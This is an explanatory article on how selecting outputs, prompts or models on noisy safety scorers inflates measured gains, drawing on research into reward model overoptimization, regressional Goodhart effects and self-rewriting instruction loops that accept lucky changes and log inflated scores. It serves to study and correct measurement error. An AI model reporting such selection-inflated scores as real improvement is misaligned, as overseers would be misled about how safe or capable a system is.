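# How much of a measured safety improvement is real and how much comes from selection

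## How selecting on a noisy score creates an apparent gain

Language models produce far more text than people can read, so developers who want to know how often a model behaves harmfully rely on scorers, which rate outputs automatically. A scorer can be a classifier trained to recognise toxic text, a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer), or a second language model that grades outputs against a rubric. Developers use the ratings both to report how safe a system is and to decide what to keep. Selecting on the ratings makes them less reliable as a measure of safety, because the items that score best are partly the safest ones and partly ones that the scorer mistakenly rated too highly. The average score of the items kept therefore overstates how safe they are.

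Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. To find out how large the bias is in a given case, you have to measure the same improvement twice. The selecting score, which was used to decide what to keep, gives the apparent gain. A held-out measurement, whose test items, scorer or test situations had no part in that decision, gives the surviving gain. The surviving gain can be nearly as large as the apparent gain, or it can be close to zero even when the apparent gain is large.

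### Where selection enters

The simplest case is an output filter, a classifier that blocks responses it rates as harmful before they reach the user. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a request and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Developers also run scorers over training data and drop the documents that score badly. In reinforcement learning, the scorer supplies the reward, so training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Finally, developers choose between whole systems. They compare several checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different moments in training), prompts or training methods on a set of test items, called the selection set, and keep the one with the best average score.

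Some of these methods change the model, and others only sort its outputs. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, but it does reduce the harmful text users receive for as long as it stays in place. If the filter is switched off, the old rate returns at once, so a low harm rate among filtered outputs doesn't show what the model would write without it. The same is true of best-of-n.

Filtering training data is different because the data isn't what gets deployed. Removing harmful documents helps only if it changes how the trained model behaves. Cleaner data isn't evidence of that change, so one has to measure the model's outputs. Choosing among checkpoints or prompts is an intermediate case. Choosing doesn't improve any of the candidates, but they may really differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real.

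### Why the best score shrinks

How large a part depends on how noisy the score is. Suppose each item has a true value T (its actual safety, higher being better) and receives a score S equal to T plus an error E. The errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true values. Both T and E follow normal distributions, and μ is the average true value. Someone picks out an item with a high score s. Its expected true value is

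E[T | S = s] = μ + λ(s − μ), where λ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

λ is the reliability of the score, the share of its variance that reflects true differences between items. The formula is the regression line that gives the best linear prediction of T from S, with slope Cov(T, S) / Var(S). Since E is unrelated to T, this slope equals Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)), which is λ. If T and E are normally distributed, the line also gives the exact conditional average of T given S. An item that scores ten points above average on a scorer with reliability 0.5 is, on average, five points better than average.

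The same shrinkage applies to the top scorer among N items, because the other items' scores add no information about its true value once its own score is known. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes the resulting overestimate as (1 − λ) times the standard deviation of the score times m_N, where m_N is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

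Suppose the true value and the noise each have variance 1, the average true value is zero, and we select the best of 16 responses by score. The score has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and m_16, the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws, is about 1.77, so the winning response scores about 2.50 on average. Because the reliability is one half, the winner's true value averages about 1.25, so half of the apparent gain is real.

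Changing the noise while leaving the true differences alone gives a less comfortable result.

| Noise variance | Reliability | Average score of the best of 16 | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

Selecting with the least accurate scorer produces the largest measured improvement but the smallest real one. Someone who compares two safety methods by their reported gains, each measured with its own scorer, could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

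Adding candidates has a milder effect. When the true values and the noise have equal variance, going from 16 candidates to 50 raises the winner's score from 2.50 to 3.18 and its true value from 1.25 to 1.59. The true value is still half the score, but the overstatement grows from 1.25 to 1.59.

Economists and decision analysts know a version of this result as the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered an analyst who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen alternative should on average be worth less than its estimate. This doesn't require a normal distribution. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best alternative, which is right on average, and the truly best alternative is worth at least as much as the winner. So the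 winner's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and higher whenever error can change the order.

Smith and Winkler give an example, quoted in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, with three alternatives that are each worth exactly zero and are estimated with an error of standard deviation 1. On average, the alternative with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85. With thirty such alternatives, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it appears to be worth about 2, an apparent gain of two standard deviations that comes entirely from selection.

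The curse weakens as the true values of the alternatives move apart. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) recomputed the expected disappointment for three alternatives with increasingly separated true values. It is 0.54 at a separation of one standard deviation of the error and 0.07 at a separation of three, where the analyst picks the right alternative 98% of the time. The original article gave 0.22 for a separation of one because of a mistake in its simulation. In safety work, gains are therefore most suspect when they come from choosing among near-equals, such as a dozen rewordings of one prompt or neighbouring checkpoints from one training run.

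### Regressional Goodhart

In discussions of AI, the same effect usually appears under Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (December 2017) split the law into four mechanisms and named this one "regressional". Selecting on a proxy selects for the goal and also for the gap between the proxy and the goal. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player who is 6′3″. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the metric as the goal plus normally distributed noise, and calls the effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

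*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes the label because nothing collapses in this situation. The proxy was decent but imperfect before anyone selected on it, and it gets no worse at the top. The objection is right about which option to choose, and Garrabrant agrees that one should still take the option with the highest score if this is the only kind of error. Selection only distorts the value that someone then reports for that option.

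In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the shrinkage formula for reward models and show that if independent, well-behaved noise were the only problem, true quality would keep rising whenever the proxy score rises. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell under heavy optimisation, so the simple model cannot be the full explanation. They suspect this happens mainly because optimised responses drift away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

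El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or actively harmful also depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider error with a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are far more common than under a bell curve. They show that if true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of selected items falls back to the average of unselected items as the selection threshold rises without limit, because an extremely high score nearly always comes from a very large error.

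Kwa and colleagues found that the scores an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to ordinary model-written text looked roughly normally distributed, which is reassuring. But they say the assumption that error and true value are independent seems to fail in practice. This is probably the bigger worry for safety scorers. A classifier that outputs a probability between 0 and 1 can't make an enormous error, but it can pass a particular kind of harmful output as safe every time.

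### One filter, three measurements

Most safety scorers output a yes or a no, so the same arithmetic takes a different form. We can describe such a classifier by its sensitivity (the share of harmful items it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless items it passes).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The filter flags 80 of the harmful outputs and 5% of the 900 harmless ones, which is 45, for a total of 125. It passes the other 875, including 20 harmful outputs.

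Of the 875 remaining outputs, 20 are harmful, a true rate of 2.3%. If the developer runs the same classifier on them again and it gives the same answers, the measured harm rate is 0%, because everything it would flag is already gone. A different classifier with the same two error rates, but with errors independent of the first one's, flags 16 of the 20 harmful outputs and about 43 of the 855 harmless ones, giving a measured rate of 6.7%.

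| Measured by | Before the filter | After the filter | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10% | 2.3% | 7.7 |
| The classifier that did the filtering | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5 |
| An independent classifier with the same error rates | 12.5% | 6.7% | 5.8 |

The held-out classifier is also wrong, but in the other direction, because it understates the improvement. Nearly three quarters of what it flags after filtering is harmless, so someone who saw only its 6.7% might conclude that the filter had let through three times as much harm as it really had. The error rates are known here, so the true rate can be calculated with a little algebra. In practice, error rates are usually estimates, and they may shift once a filter has changed the mix of outputs.

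This example depends on the second classifier's errors being independent of the first's. Suppose the second classifier misses exactly the 20 harmful outputs that the first one missed, but has its own false alarms. It would then report 4.9%, which is lower and looks better, but all the text it flagged would be harmless. If it also shared the first classifier's false alarms, it would report 0% and seem to confirm a perfect result.

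The filter in the example labels 93.5% of the original outputs correctly, and a developer could have established that honestly on fresh data before using it, but the 0% is still wrong. Researchers outside AI also often treat a model's accuracy as evidence that a gain is real. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys studies that use a predictive model both to choose a policy and to estimate how well it would do. Of the papers surveyed, 25 (47%) defended the estimate by citing the model's predictive accuracy. The survey concludes that accuracy does not rule out spurious gains, even when the data come from a randomised trial, because accuracy is an average over all cases and selection favours those where the model's errors make the result look better.

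### Improvement with no intervention

Selecting the worst cases can also create an apparent gain for a fix that does nothing. For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 safety prompts. A first run produces about 100 failures. The developer applies a remedy that has no effect, reruns those 100 prompts and finds about 10 failures. The failure rate on the selected prompts has dropped from 100% to about 10%, even though the model's chance of failing each prompt is still 10%.

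The model has not changed. If the developer had also rerun the other 900 prompts, about 90 of them would have failed this time, for the same total of 100. The prompts that failed the first time did so only by chance, so they were no more likely than the others to fail again.

This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for extreme scores to score less extremely on a second measurement. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* explains that people tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so almost any treatment begun then will be followed by recovery, whether or not it works. In *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, McCambridge,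 Kypri and McElduff (2014) followed 967 people in New Zealand who answered a questionnaire about their drinking twice, six months apart. The higher the first score, the more it had fallen by the second. McCambridge and colleagues wanted to know whether regression to the mean accounts for part of the improvement that trials of brief counselling regularly find in people who received no counselling.

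The shrinkage formula also applies to repeated measurements. If the noise in a second measurement is independent of the first, the second score should on average equal the item's true value, which the formula places a fraction λ of the way from the average to the first score. In the example, all prompts are equally risky, so the reliability λ is zero and the scores regress all the way to the average. Real prompts differ in risk. If 200 of the 1,000 fail half the time and the rest never fail, the overall failure rate is still 10%, but rerunning the failures gives a rate of 50% instead of 10%. If 100 prompts always fail and the others never do, the failure rate on the rerun stays at 100%.

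Real models fall between those extremes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). A language-model judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the answers to 18% to 28% of prompts did not all get the same label. Even at temperature zero, where a model should give nearly the same answer each time, this happened for 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because the judge changed its label.

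The models consistently refused most prompts, and within each model, the prompts with more compliance were also less stable. These are the prompts most likely to be listed as failures after a single run. One model fully complied with a request for copyrighted content in 7 of 20 runs. If a developer saw it comply once and then retested it without changing anything, there would be roughly a two-in-three chance that the problem would appear fixed. These models are small, and the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones, but the remedy requires little extra work at any size.

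That remedy is an untouched control. An evaluator splits the 100 failed prompts at random into two halves, applies the fix to only one, and reruns both. Because the split is random, both halves regress by the same amount on average, and the difference between their failure rates measures the effect of the fix. If the fix is useless, both halves fail at 10% on the rerun. If it halves the failure rate, the treated half fails at 5% and the control at 10%. A before-and-after comparison would barely distinguish the two cases, since it would show a 90% reduction for the useless fix and 95% for the effective one. Rerunning the full set of 1,000 prompts with and without the fix also works, because those prompts weren't chosen for having failed.

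### Three reasons a gain may not survive

To deal with regressional error, Garrabrant advises selecting with one proxy and measuring with a second whose error is independent of the first's. It is hard to know which errors a second measurement samples afresh. A gain can disappear because it came from chance on a finite selection set, from the scorer's own errors, or from training that fitted the model only to the situations in the test.

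Chance is the easiest source of apparent gain to see. Suppose 16 prompts all leave a model with a true failure rate of 10%, and each is tested on 100 items. The measured rate for any one prompt has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the best of the 16 will have a measured failure rate of about 5%. The failure rate appears to have halved, even though the prompts are equally good. With 1,600 items per prompt, the best measured rate would be nearly 9%. Retesting the chosen prompt on new items reveals this error, and using more items for selection reduces it.

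A larger validation set can also improve the choice itself. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports an experiment with MIPROv2, a program that proposes instructions for a language model and keeps the one that scores best on a validation set. The task was to classify questions, which is unrelated to safety but easy to score. With a small validation set, the measured improvement from the winning instruction was 5.5 points too high. With a larger one, it was only 0.7 points too high, and the gain on held-out data rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

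Scoring more items doesn't remove the scorer's own errors. A judge that mistakes a polite tone for a refusal will keep making that mistake however many outputs it scores. Suppose that half of the noise variance of 1 in the best-of-16 example comes from chance, which changes on every measurement, and half from the scorer's fixed misjudgment of each item. The winner still scores 2.50, and its true value is still 1.25. If the developer measures it repeatedly with the same scorer, the chance part averages out but the misjudgment stays, so the new figure is about 1.87. This removes only half of the overstatement, though it looks like a full correction for the winner's curse. Removing the rest requires a scorer with different errors, or human raters.

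Scorers differ enough for this to matter. In Larsen's study, two language-model judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, applied the same three-way rubric to the same answers from two of the models. They agreed on 89.1% of the labels, so about one answer in nine changed category depending on the judge.

Training can produce a gain that passes both of those checks but does not extend far beyond the kind of question tested. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose students sit two correlated tests. If the teacher drills general test-taking skills, scores rise, but they no longer indicate the same thing about the students, and further drilling may add little of value. Similarly, suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, using only blunt questions in English. The model may learn to refuse dangerous requests in general, or only blunt English questions that contain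 certain words. In either case, a test with new questions of the same kind and careful human raters would show a large, real improvement on such questions. Only a test in a different kind of situation, such as a long conversation in which the dangerous request arrives in pieces, could distinguish these cases.

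## Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems improve themselves by editing the instructions they run on. In each round, a language model proposes a few rewrites of the current instruction, a program scores them on a small set of test items, and the best rewrite replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. After twenty rounds, the logged score has risen. But each replacement was chosen using noisy scores, usually on the same items, so it's impossible to tell from the log alone how much of the rise is real.

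In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Litao Hu and Yutong Tang ran hundreds of loops in which a model rewrote its own instruction. They scored the instructions both on the items used to select them and on 600 held-out items. In the main experiment, a small Qwen2.5 model (1.5 or 7 billion parameters) both solved the task and rewrote the instruction, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model received its current instruction and four examples it had got wrong, then wrote four rewrites. These were scored on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same throughout a run. The best rewrite replaced the current instruction whenever it scored higher, a rule known as greedy acceptance.

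None of the tasks concerns safety. In TREC the model sorts questions into 50 types, in Banking77 it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request, and in GSM8K it solves school arithmetic problems. Each item has a known right answer, so scorer bias has almost no effect. The gap between the score used for selection and held-out accuracy comes mostly from luck with a small set of items, so it is a good estimate of how much chance contributes.

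Safety test sets can be just as small. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's memory, tuned a protective instruction with GEPA, a program that automates this kind of rewriting. One validation score from the tuning is based on only 24 items, of which the starting instruction handled 6 correctly. *SecureForge* (2026) used GEPA and a version of MIPRO, the optimizer from the previous section, to reduce vulnerabilities in code written by language models. The same arithmetic applies to safety scores as to accuracy, and the scorer's mistakes add further error.

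### The error in a single decision

Hu and Tang model one round as follows. Rewrite number k has a true effect Δ_k on accuracy, relative to the incumbent. The loop sees

measured gain of rewrite k = Δ_k + c + η_k.

The term η_k is the chance error specific to rewrite k on the selection items. The term c is an error that all four rewrites share, because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happened to do badly on those 16 items, every rewrite looks better than it is by the same amount. The shared error can't change which rewrite scores highest, but it can change whether that rewrite appears to beat the incumbent.

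Let s be the standard deviation of the true effects and e that of the rewrites' own errors. The measured gain of the best-scoring rewrite then exceeds its true gain, on average, by

(1 − λ) σ m_K + E[c], where σ² = s² + e² and λ = s²/σ².

The first term is the shrinkage result from the previous section, applied to differences among the rewrites. The second term is zero if the selection items are fresh. For K = 4 rewrites, m_K is about 1.03. If s is 7 percentage points and e is 5.6, a plausible value for 16 items in these experiments, the winner's measured gain is about 3.6 points too high. With 256 items, e falls to 1.4 and the overstatement falls to 0.3 points.

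This describes the best-scoring rewrite before the loop decides whether to keep it. Keeping only rewrites with a positive measured gain adds further bias, which is worst when most rewrites do harm. For example, if a rewrite lowers accuracy by 8 points and the measurement error averages zero with a standard deviation of 8 points, the loop accepts the rewrite only when the error adds more than 8 points. This happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error adds 12.2 points on average, so the log shows an average gain of 4.2 points.

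Most rewrites were harmful. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items, including those the loop rejected. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using stronger models to propose the rewrites changed these figures little.

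The model's predictions are accurate on average. For changes accepted in the first generation, before any earlier decision had used the selection set, it predicts an overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items, and the observed figure is 9.1. Predictions for individual settings are off by several points (12.9 observed against 7.0 predicted on Banking77, from four accepted changes), so the formula is poorly suited to correcting a single result.

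Later generations are harder to model because the items have already been used to choose the incumbent. An incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which the next rewrite has to beat. With 16 items, the measured gains of rewrites accepted against such an incumbent were 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the formula for fresh items. These smaller errors still accumulated, so relative to the starting instruction, the incumbent's score was inflated by 7.6 points in the first three generations and by 13.6 in the second half of the run.

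In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried the apparent fix of drawing new selection items every generation, the loop accepted twice as many changes but ended with a smaller held-out gain, 14.4 points against 21.3. An incumbent's inflated score apparently helps keep the loop from accepting bad proposals when there are many, although three runs per version are too few to settle this.

### Sixteen items against 256

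For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed five hypotheses in writing before the first run and used eight random seeds per setting. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. "Excess" is the final selecting score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
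| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final selecting score was 13 to 20 points too high with the smallest selection set, but only 1 to 5 points too high with the largest. On Banking77, the selecting score rose by 12.5 points over the 16-item runs while held-out accuracy fell slightly. On TREC, much of the improvement was real. A large excess can therefore accompany a real improvement, but it is impossible to tell from the selecting score alone which task improved.

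Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce larger real gains. This happened on TREC, but there was no detectable effect on GSM8K. An earlier exploratory study found that 16-item loops lowered Banking77 accuracy by 5.4 points, but this did not replicate. Their clearest result, the fall in the excess, was not statistically significant on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, and few deployed systems start from one. Starting from an instruction that already works is a more relevant test for safety. Hu and Tang gave Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, the final instruction from one of its own earlier runs and let it continue rewriting. The averages below are for the four seeds they had planned.

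| Task | Selection items | Apparent gain | Surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 items, the entire apparent gain was an artefact. Four more seeds were added after these results were seen, so the combined analysis is exploratory. Across all eight seeds, the 16-item loops still overstated their gains by 16.3 points on TREC and 11.5 on Banking77. Real improvements were also rare on TREC, where only 5% of rewrites beat the competent instruction and the average rewrite scored 14 points lower.

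### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang's loop is deliberately simple, so they also tested two optimizers that other people use. One of them, GEPA, keeps a pool of candidate instructions. A language model reads failures on a few training items and drafts a new candidate, which joins the pool if it does better on those items. GEPA returns the candidate that scores best on a validation set, which serves as the selection set.

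With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA's validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the score rose by 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2, which is within the margin of error of zero. On GSM8K, where the model already solved 95% of problems, the score rose by 6.2 points, but the returned program was 0.9 points worse. When GEPA started from its own best earlier program, the validation score rose by 25.0 points on both classification tasks, and the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. These findings apply to the validation scores that a user sees while tuning. They don't undermine the published results in the paper that introduced GEPA, because it reports accuracy on separate test sets.

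Larger validation sets made the reported gain more accurate but did not produce better instructions. With 256 items, the apparent and surviving gains at 1,000 scored answers differed by at most 3 points, but the surviving gain was about the same as with 16. Testing a candidate on 16 items uses fewer scored answers, so GEPA could try far more candidates. With 2,250 scored answers, its pool held 91 programs in the 16-item runs and 9 in the 256-item runs. The larger search seems to have made up for the less reliable selection. A developer who wants a good instruction may reasonably choose a small validation set, as long as no one later cites the instruction's score on that set.

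MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions in advance, so a small validation set doesn't let it try more of them. This fits the TREC result in the previous section, where the larger set led to a better instruction. On Banking77, programs scored on 16 validation items appeared 5 points better than the starting program but were actually 1.6 points worse. In three of the ten 16-item runs across both tasks, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting program.

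### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If greedy acceptance lets in lucky rewrites, a loop could require stronger evidence before accepting one. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test based on betting. The test runs the rewrite and the current instructions on the same items and ignores items that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining item, it bets half of an imaginary stake that the rewrite got it right. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The stake starts at 1, and the loop accepts the rewrite once it reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the rewrite is no better than the current instructions, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of the stake reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

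In Shawn's experiments, small Qwen2.5 models solved arithmetic problems while a separate language model proposed edits to their prompts. Shawn used 40 items to select edits and 120 fresh items to check them. When no large real improvement was available, greedy acceptance let in 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those showed no benefit on the fresh items. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under greedy acceptance. PACE accepted less than one edit per run. In another experiment, Shawn planted a harmful sentence in the prompt so that removing it was a known improvement, and PACE accepted only that edit.

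The 5% guarantee covers each decision separately, so a run that tests 100 useless rewrites could still accept about five of them. Hu and Tang also note that picking the best of four rewrites before testing it, or reusing the items across generations, voids even the single-decision guarantee. *TAME* (2026) addresses part of this by first screening drafts with a rule that takes little compute. This changes how many decisions a run needs to test formally, but the paper's evidence on screening comes only from synthetic problems.

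Over whole runs, none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang pre-registered beat greedy acceptance. One rule, select-then-confirm, chooses the best rewrite on half of the selection set and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half. With 16 items, it ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average. Another, which set its threshold using a pilot estimate of how often rewrites help, ended 2.1 points below. Neither difference is statistically significant. A conventional significance test did clearly worse than greedy acceptance on TREC, by 7.4 points with the 1.5B model and 12.3 with the 7B. In exploratory runs, a betting test related to PACE never accepted a change on 16 items, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points on TREC.

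On isolated decisions with fresh items, the pilot-based rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mostly by accepting less often. In a whole run, however, the incumbent's inflated score may already make acceptance somewhat more cautious. On TREC, where large real gains are available early, more caution mainly means missing those gains.

Someone editing the safety instructions of a deployed system may prefer the significance test to greedy acceptance, even if it means missing some improvements. In the pre-registered 16-item runs, greedy acceptance let in 69 changes, 19 of which lowered held-out accuracy. The significance test accepted only three changes, none of which lowered it.

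### Checking the result on 64 new items

Checking the loop's result on new items requires less computation than changing the loop. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the one the loop had kept after 19 generations on 64 items the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a 16-item loop uses to score candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the score used for selection overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and scoring on the unused items reduced that average error to zero.

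A single audit is still imprecise. Its root-mean-square error was 5.7 points, down from 15.5 for the score used for selection, but the average true gain was only 6.2. Sampling theory predicts an error of about this size. If two instructions give different results on a fifth of the items, the difference between their scores on 64 items has a standard error of between 5 and 6 points. With 400 items, it would be a little over 2. An audit of 64 items can therefore reveal that a gain of 25 points is spurious, but it can't establish that a gain of 3 is real.

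Hu and Tang also tried to correct the gain using only the loop's own logs, by shrinking each winner's lead according to the estimated noise. This required no new items and removed nearly all of the average bias, but the typical error stayed at 10.7 points. The correction can't detect the error that all candidates share through the incumbent. The section after next covers statistical corrections of this kind.

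### A loop that cannot improve

Another way to measure the artefact is to run the loop when no improvement is possible. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what to expect. Suppose a loop tests N proposals, all exactly as good as the starting system, and accepts each one that scores higher than the incumbent. If the scores' errors are independent, the newest of i scores is the highest so far with probability 1/i. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

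1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000. The expected true gain is zero. The apparent gain is the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of N + 1 standard normal draws, if the errors are normal. For a system with 80% accuracy on 100 items, the standard deviation is 4 points, so 99 worthless proposals would produce an apparent gain of about 10.

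Real loops score every proposal on the same items, which makes the errors correlated and the artefact smaller. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing. Rescoring the current instructions each round makes the artefact larger, because new proposals no longer have to beat an earlier lucky score. The formula is therefore a reference point, and a developer who wants the actual figure has to run a control, using the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that can't help.

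Accepting changes that leave the score unchanged makes the problem worse. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) simulated a loop that keeps any change that doesn't lower the score and never removes one. The loop accepted a safeguard the first time it was proposed, even though the safeguard did nothing and the failure it was meant to prevent had never happened. A growing list of accepted safeguards is therefore weak evidence that a system is getting safer.

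Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 19% included a control that removed or randomised the feedback, and 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used for any selection. A language model did much of the classifying. In a random sample that people classified and checked, the share that tested on unused tasks was 45%.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to training that changes a model's weights. They evaluated an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way as the trained versions. One common statistic counts the problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training and solved at least once afterwards. When they evaluated the untrained copy twice, it appeared to have learned to solve 7 of the 25 competition problems it had failed the first time, each because of one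 lucky answer in 128 attempts.

Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven apparent gains but did not fully fix the problem. Xu and colleagues had eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, and across all 110 ordered pairs of them, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still appeared to be new gains. A model trained on its own majority answers scored 4.8% on that measure, no better than no training. They then pooled the eleven evaluations and tested each problem against the pool, which gave no false detections when they held out each untrained evaluation in turn. Training on a stronger model's answers still produced clear gains on rarely solved problems under this test, so the test does not remove every gain.

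Xu and colleagues also ran a small safety test. With 10 harmful requests, the model's refusal rate seemed to fall by 10 points during self-training, consistent with earlier reports that such training erodes safety, but the effect disappeared with 50 requests. When they ran the 50-request test three times on the same saved models, the refusal rate of the model trained on majority answers changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant on its own. They conclude only that any real change is smaller than about 11 points. They sampled four answers per request, but answers to the same request tend to agree, so a more precise estimate would take more requests rather than more answers to each.

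## The best of 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments

Researchers usually guard against an inflated tuning score by measuring the final prompt on a separate test set. This works for one prompt, but if they run several optimizers several times, test every resulting prompt and report the best, they are using the test set for selection too. Fairness studies often add another selection by reporting the result for whichever group the system serves worst.

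Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined what such a gain measures. They used prompts to turn Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, into a toxicity classifier. The system being improved was therefore itself a scorer, and they checked its answers against human labels. The starting prompt told the model to label online comments from the CivilComments dataset as toxic or harmless. Optimizers, including GEPA from the previous section, rewrote this prompt into 25 distinct new ones. Marchenko and Somov added 11 versions that changed only the rule for unsure cases, which made the classifier stricter or more lenient, for a total of 36 prompts to compare with the original.

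The test comments fall into eight groups by the identity they mention, such as black, white or Muslim people. Each group has about 400 comments, half of them toxic. A good average can hide poor results for one group, so *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes CivilComments, scores a classifier by its result on the group where it does worst.

Marchenko and Somov used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, within each identity group. The WILDS measure is plain accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label, and a prompt can raise it just by flagging fewer comments. One prompt improved accuracy on harmless comments mentioning black people by 22 points, but the share of toxic ones it caught fell from 82.4% to 60.8%. Balanced accuracy for that group therefore barely changed, going from 67.7% to 67.9%.

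### Two selections in one number

Write A_g(p) for the measured balanced accuracy of prompt p on group g. The reported gain is

max over p of [min over g of A_g(p)] − min over g of A_g(starting prompt).

Choosing the highest-scoring of the 36 prompts favours those that were lucky with the test items. However, each prompt is scored on its worst group, and this biases the score downward because the lowest-scoring group is often one with unlucky items. Marchenko and Somov estimate that this makes a typical prompt's worst-group score on CivilComments 1.3 points too low. The starting prompt's score has the same kind of bias, so much of the bias should cancel when the gain is calculated.

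The noise doesn't cancel, because each group contains only a fraction of the test and it is often unclear which group is really the worst. The starting prompt scored lowest on comments mentioning white people, but that group stayed lowest in only 44% of resampled test sets. The worst-group scores of two prompts may therefore describe different groups. When Marchenko and Somov split the test in half many times, only 60% of the worst-group differences they detected on one half held up on the other, compared with 89% of the differences in the average over groups.

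### How much the best prompt gains by chance

Marchenko and Somov used the bootstrap to estimate the gain that luck alone would produce. The bootstrap imitates collecting a new test set by resampling the old one.

1. Draw comments from the existing test set with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep the number of toxic and harmless comments in each group fixed, and score every prompt on the same draw.
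2. Compute each prompt's gain over the starting prompt, then subtract the gain that prompt had on the original test. A prompt that gained 1.9 points originally and 3.0 on the new draw is left with 1.1.
3. Record the largest of the 36 remainders.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times and average the recorded values.

The subtraction removes any advantage a prompt showed on the original test and leaves the variation from the choice of items. The average, called the chance baseline, estimates the gain one should expect from the best-scoring prompt if all 36 were exactly as good as the original.

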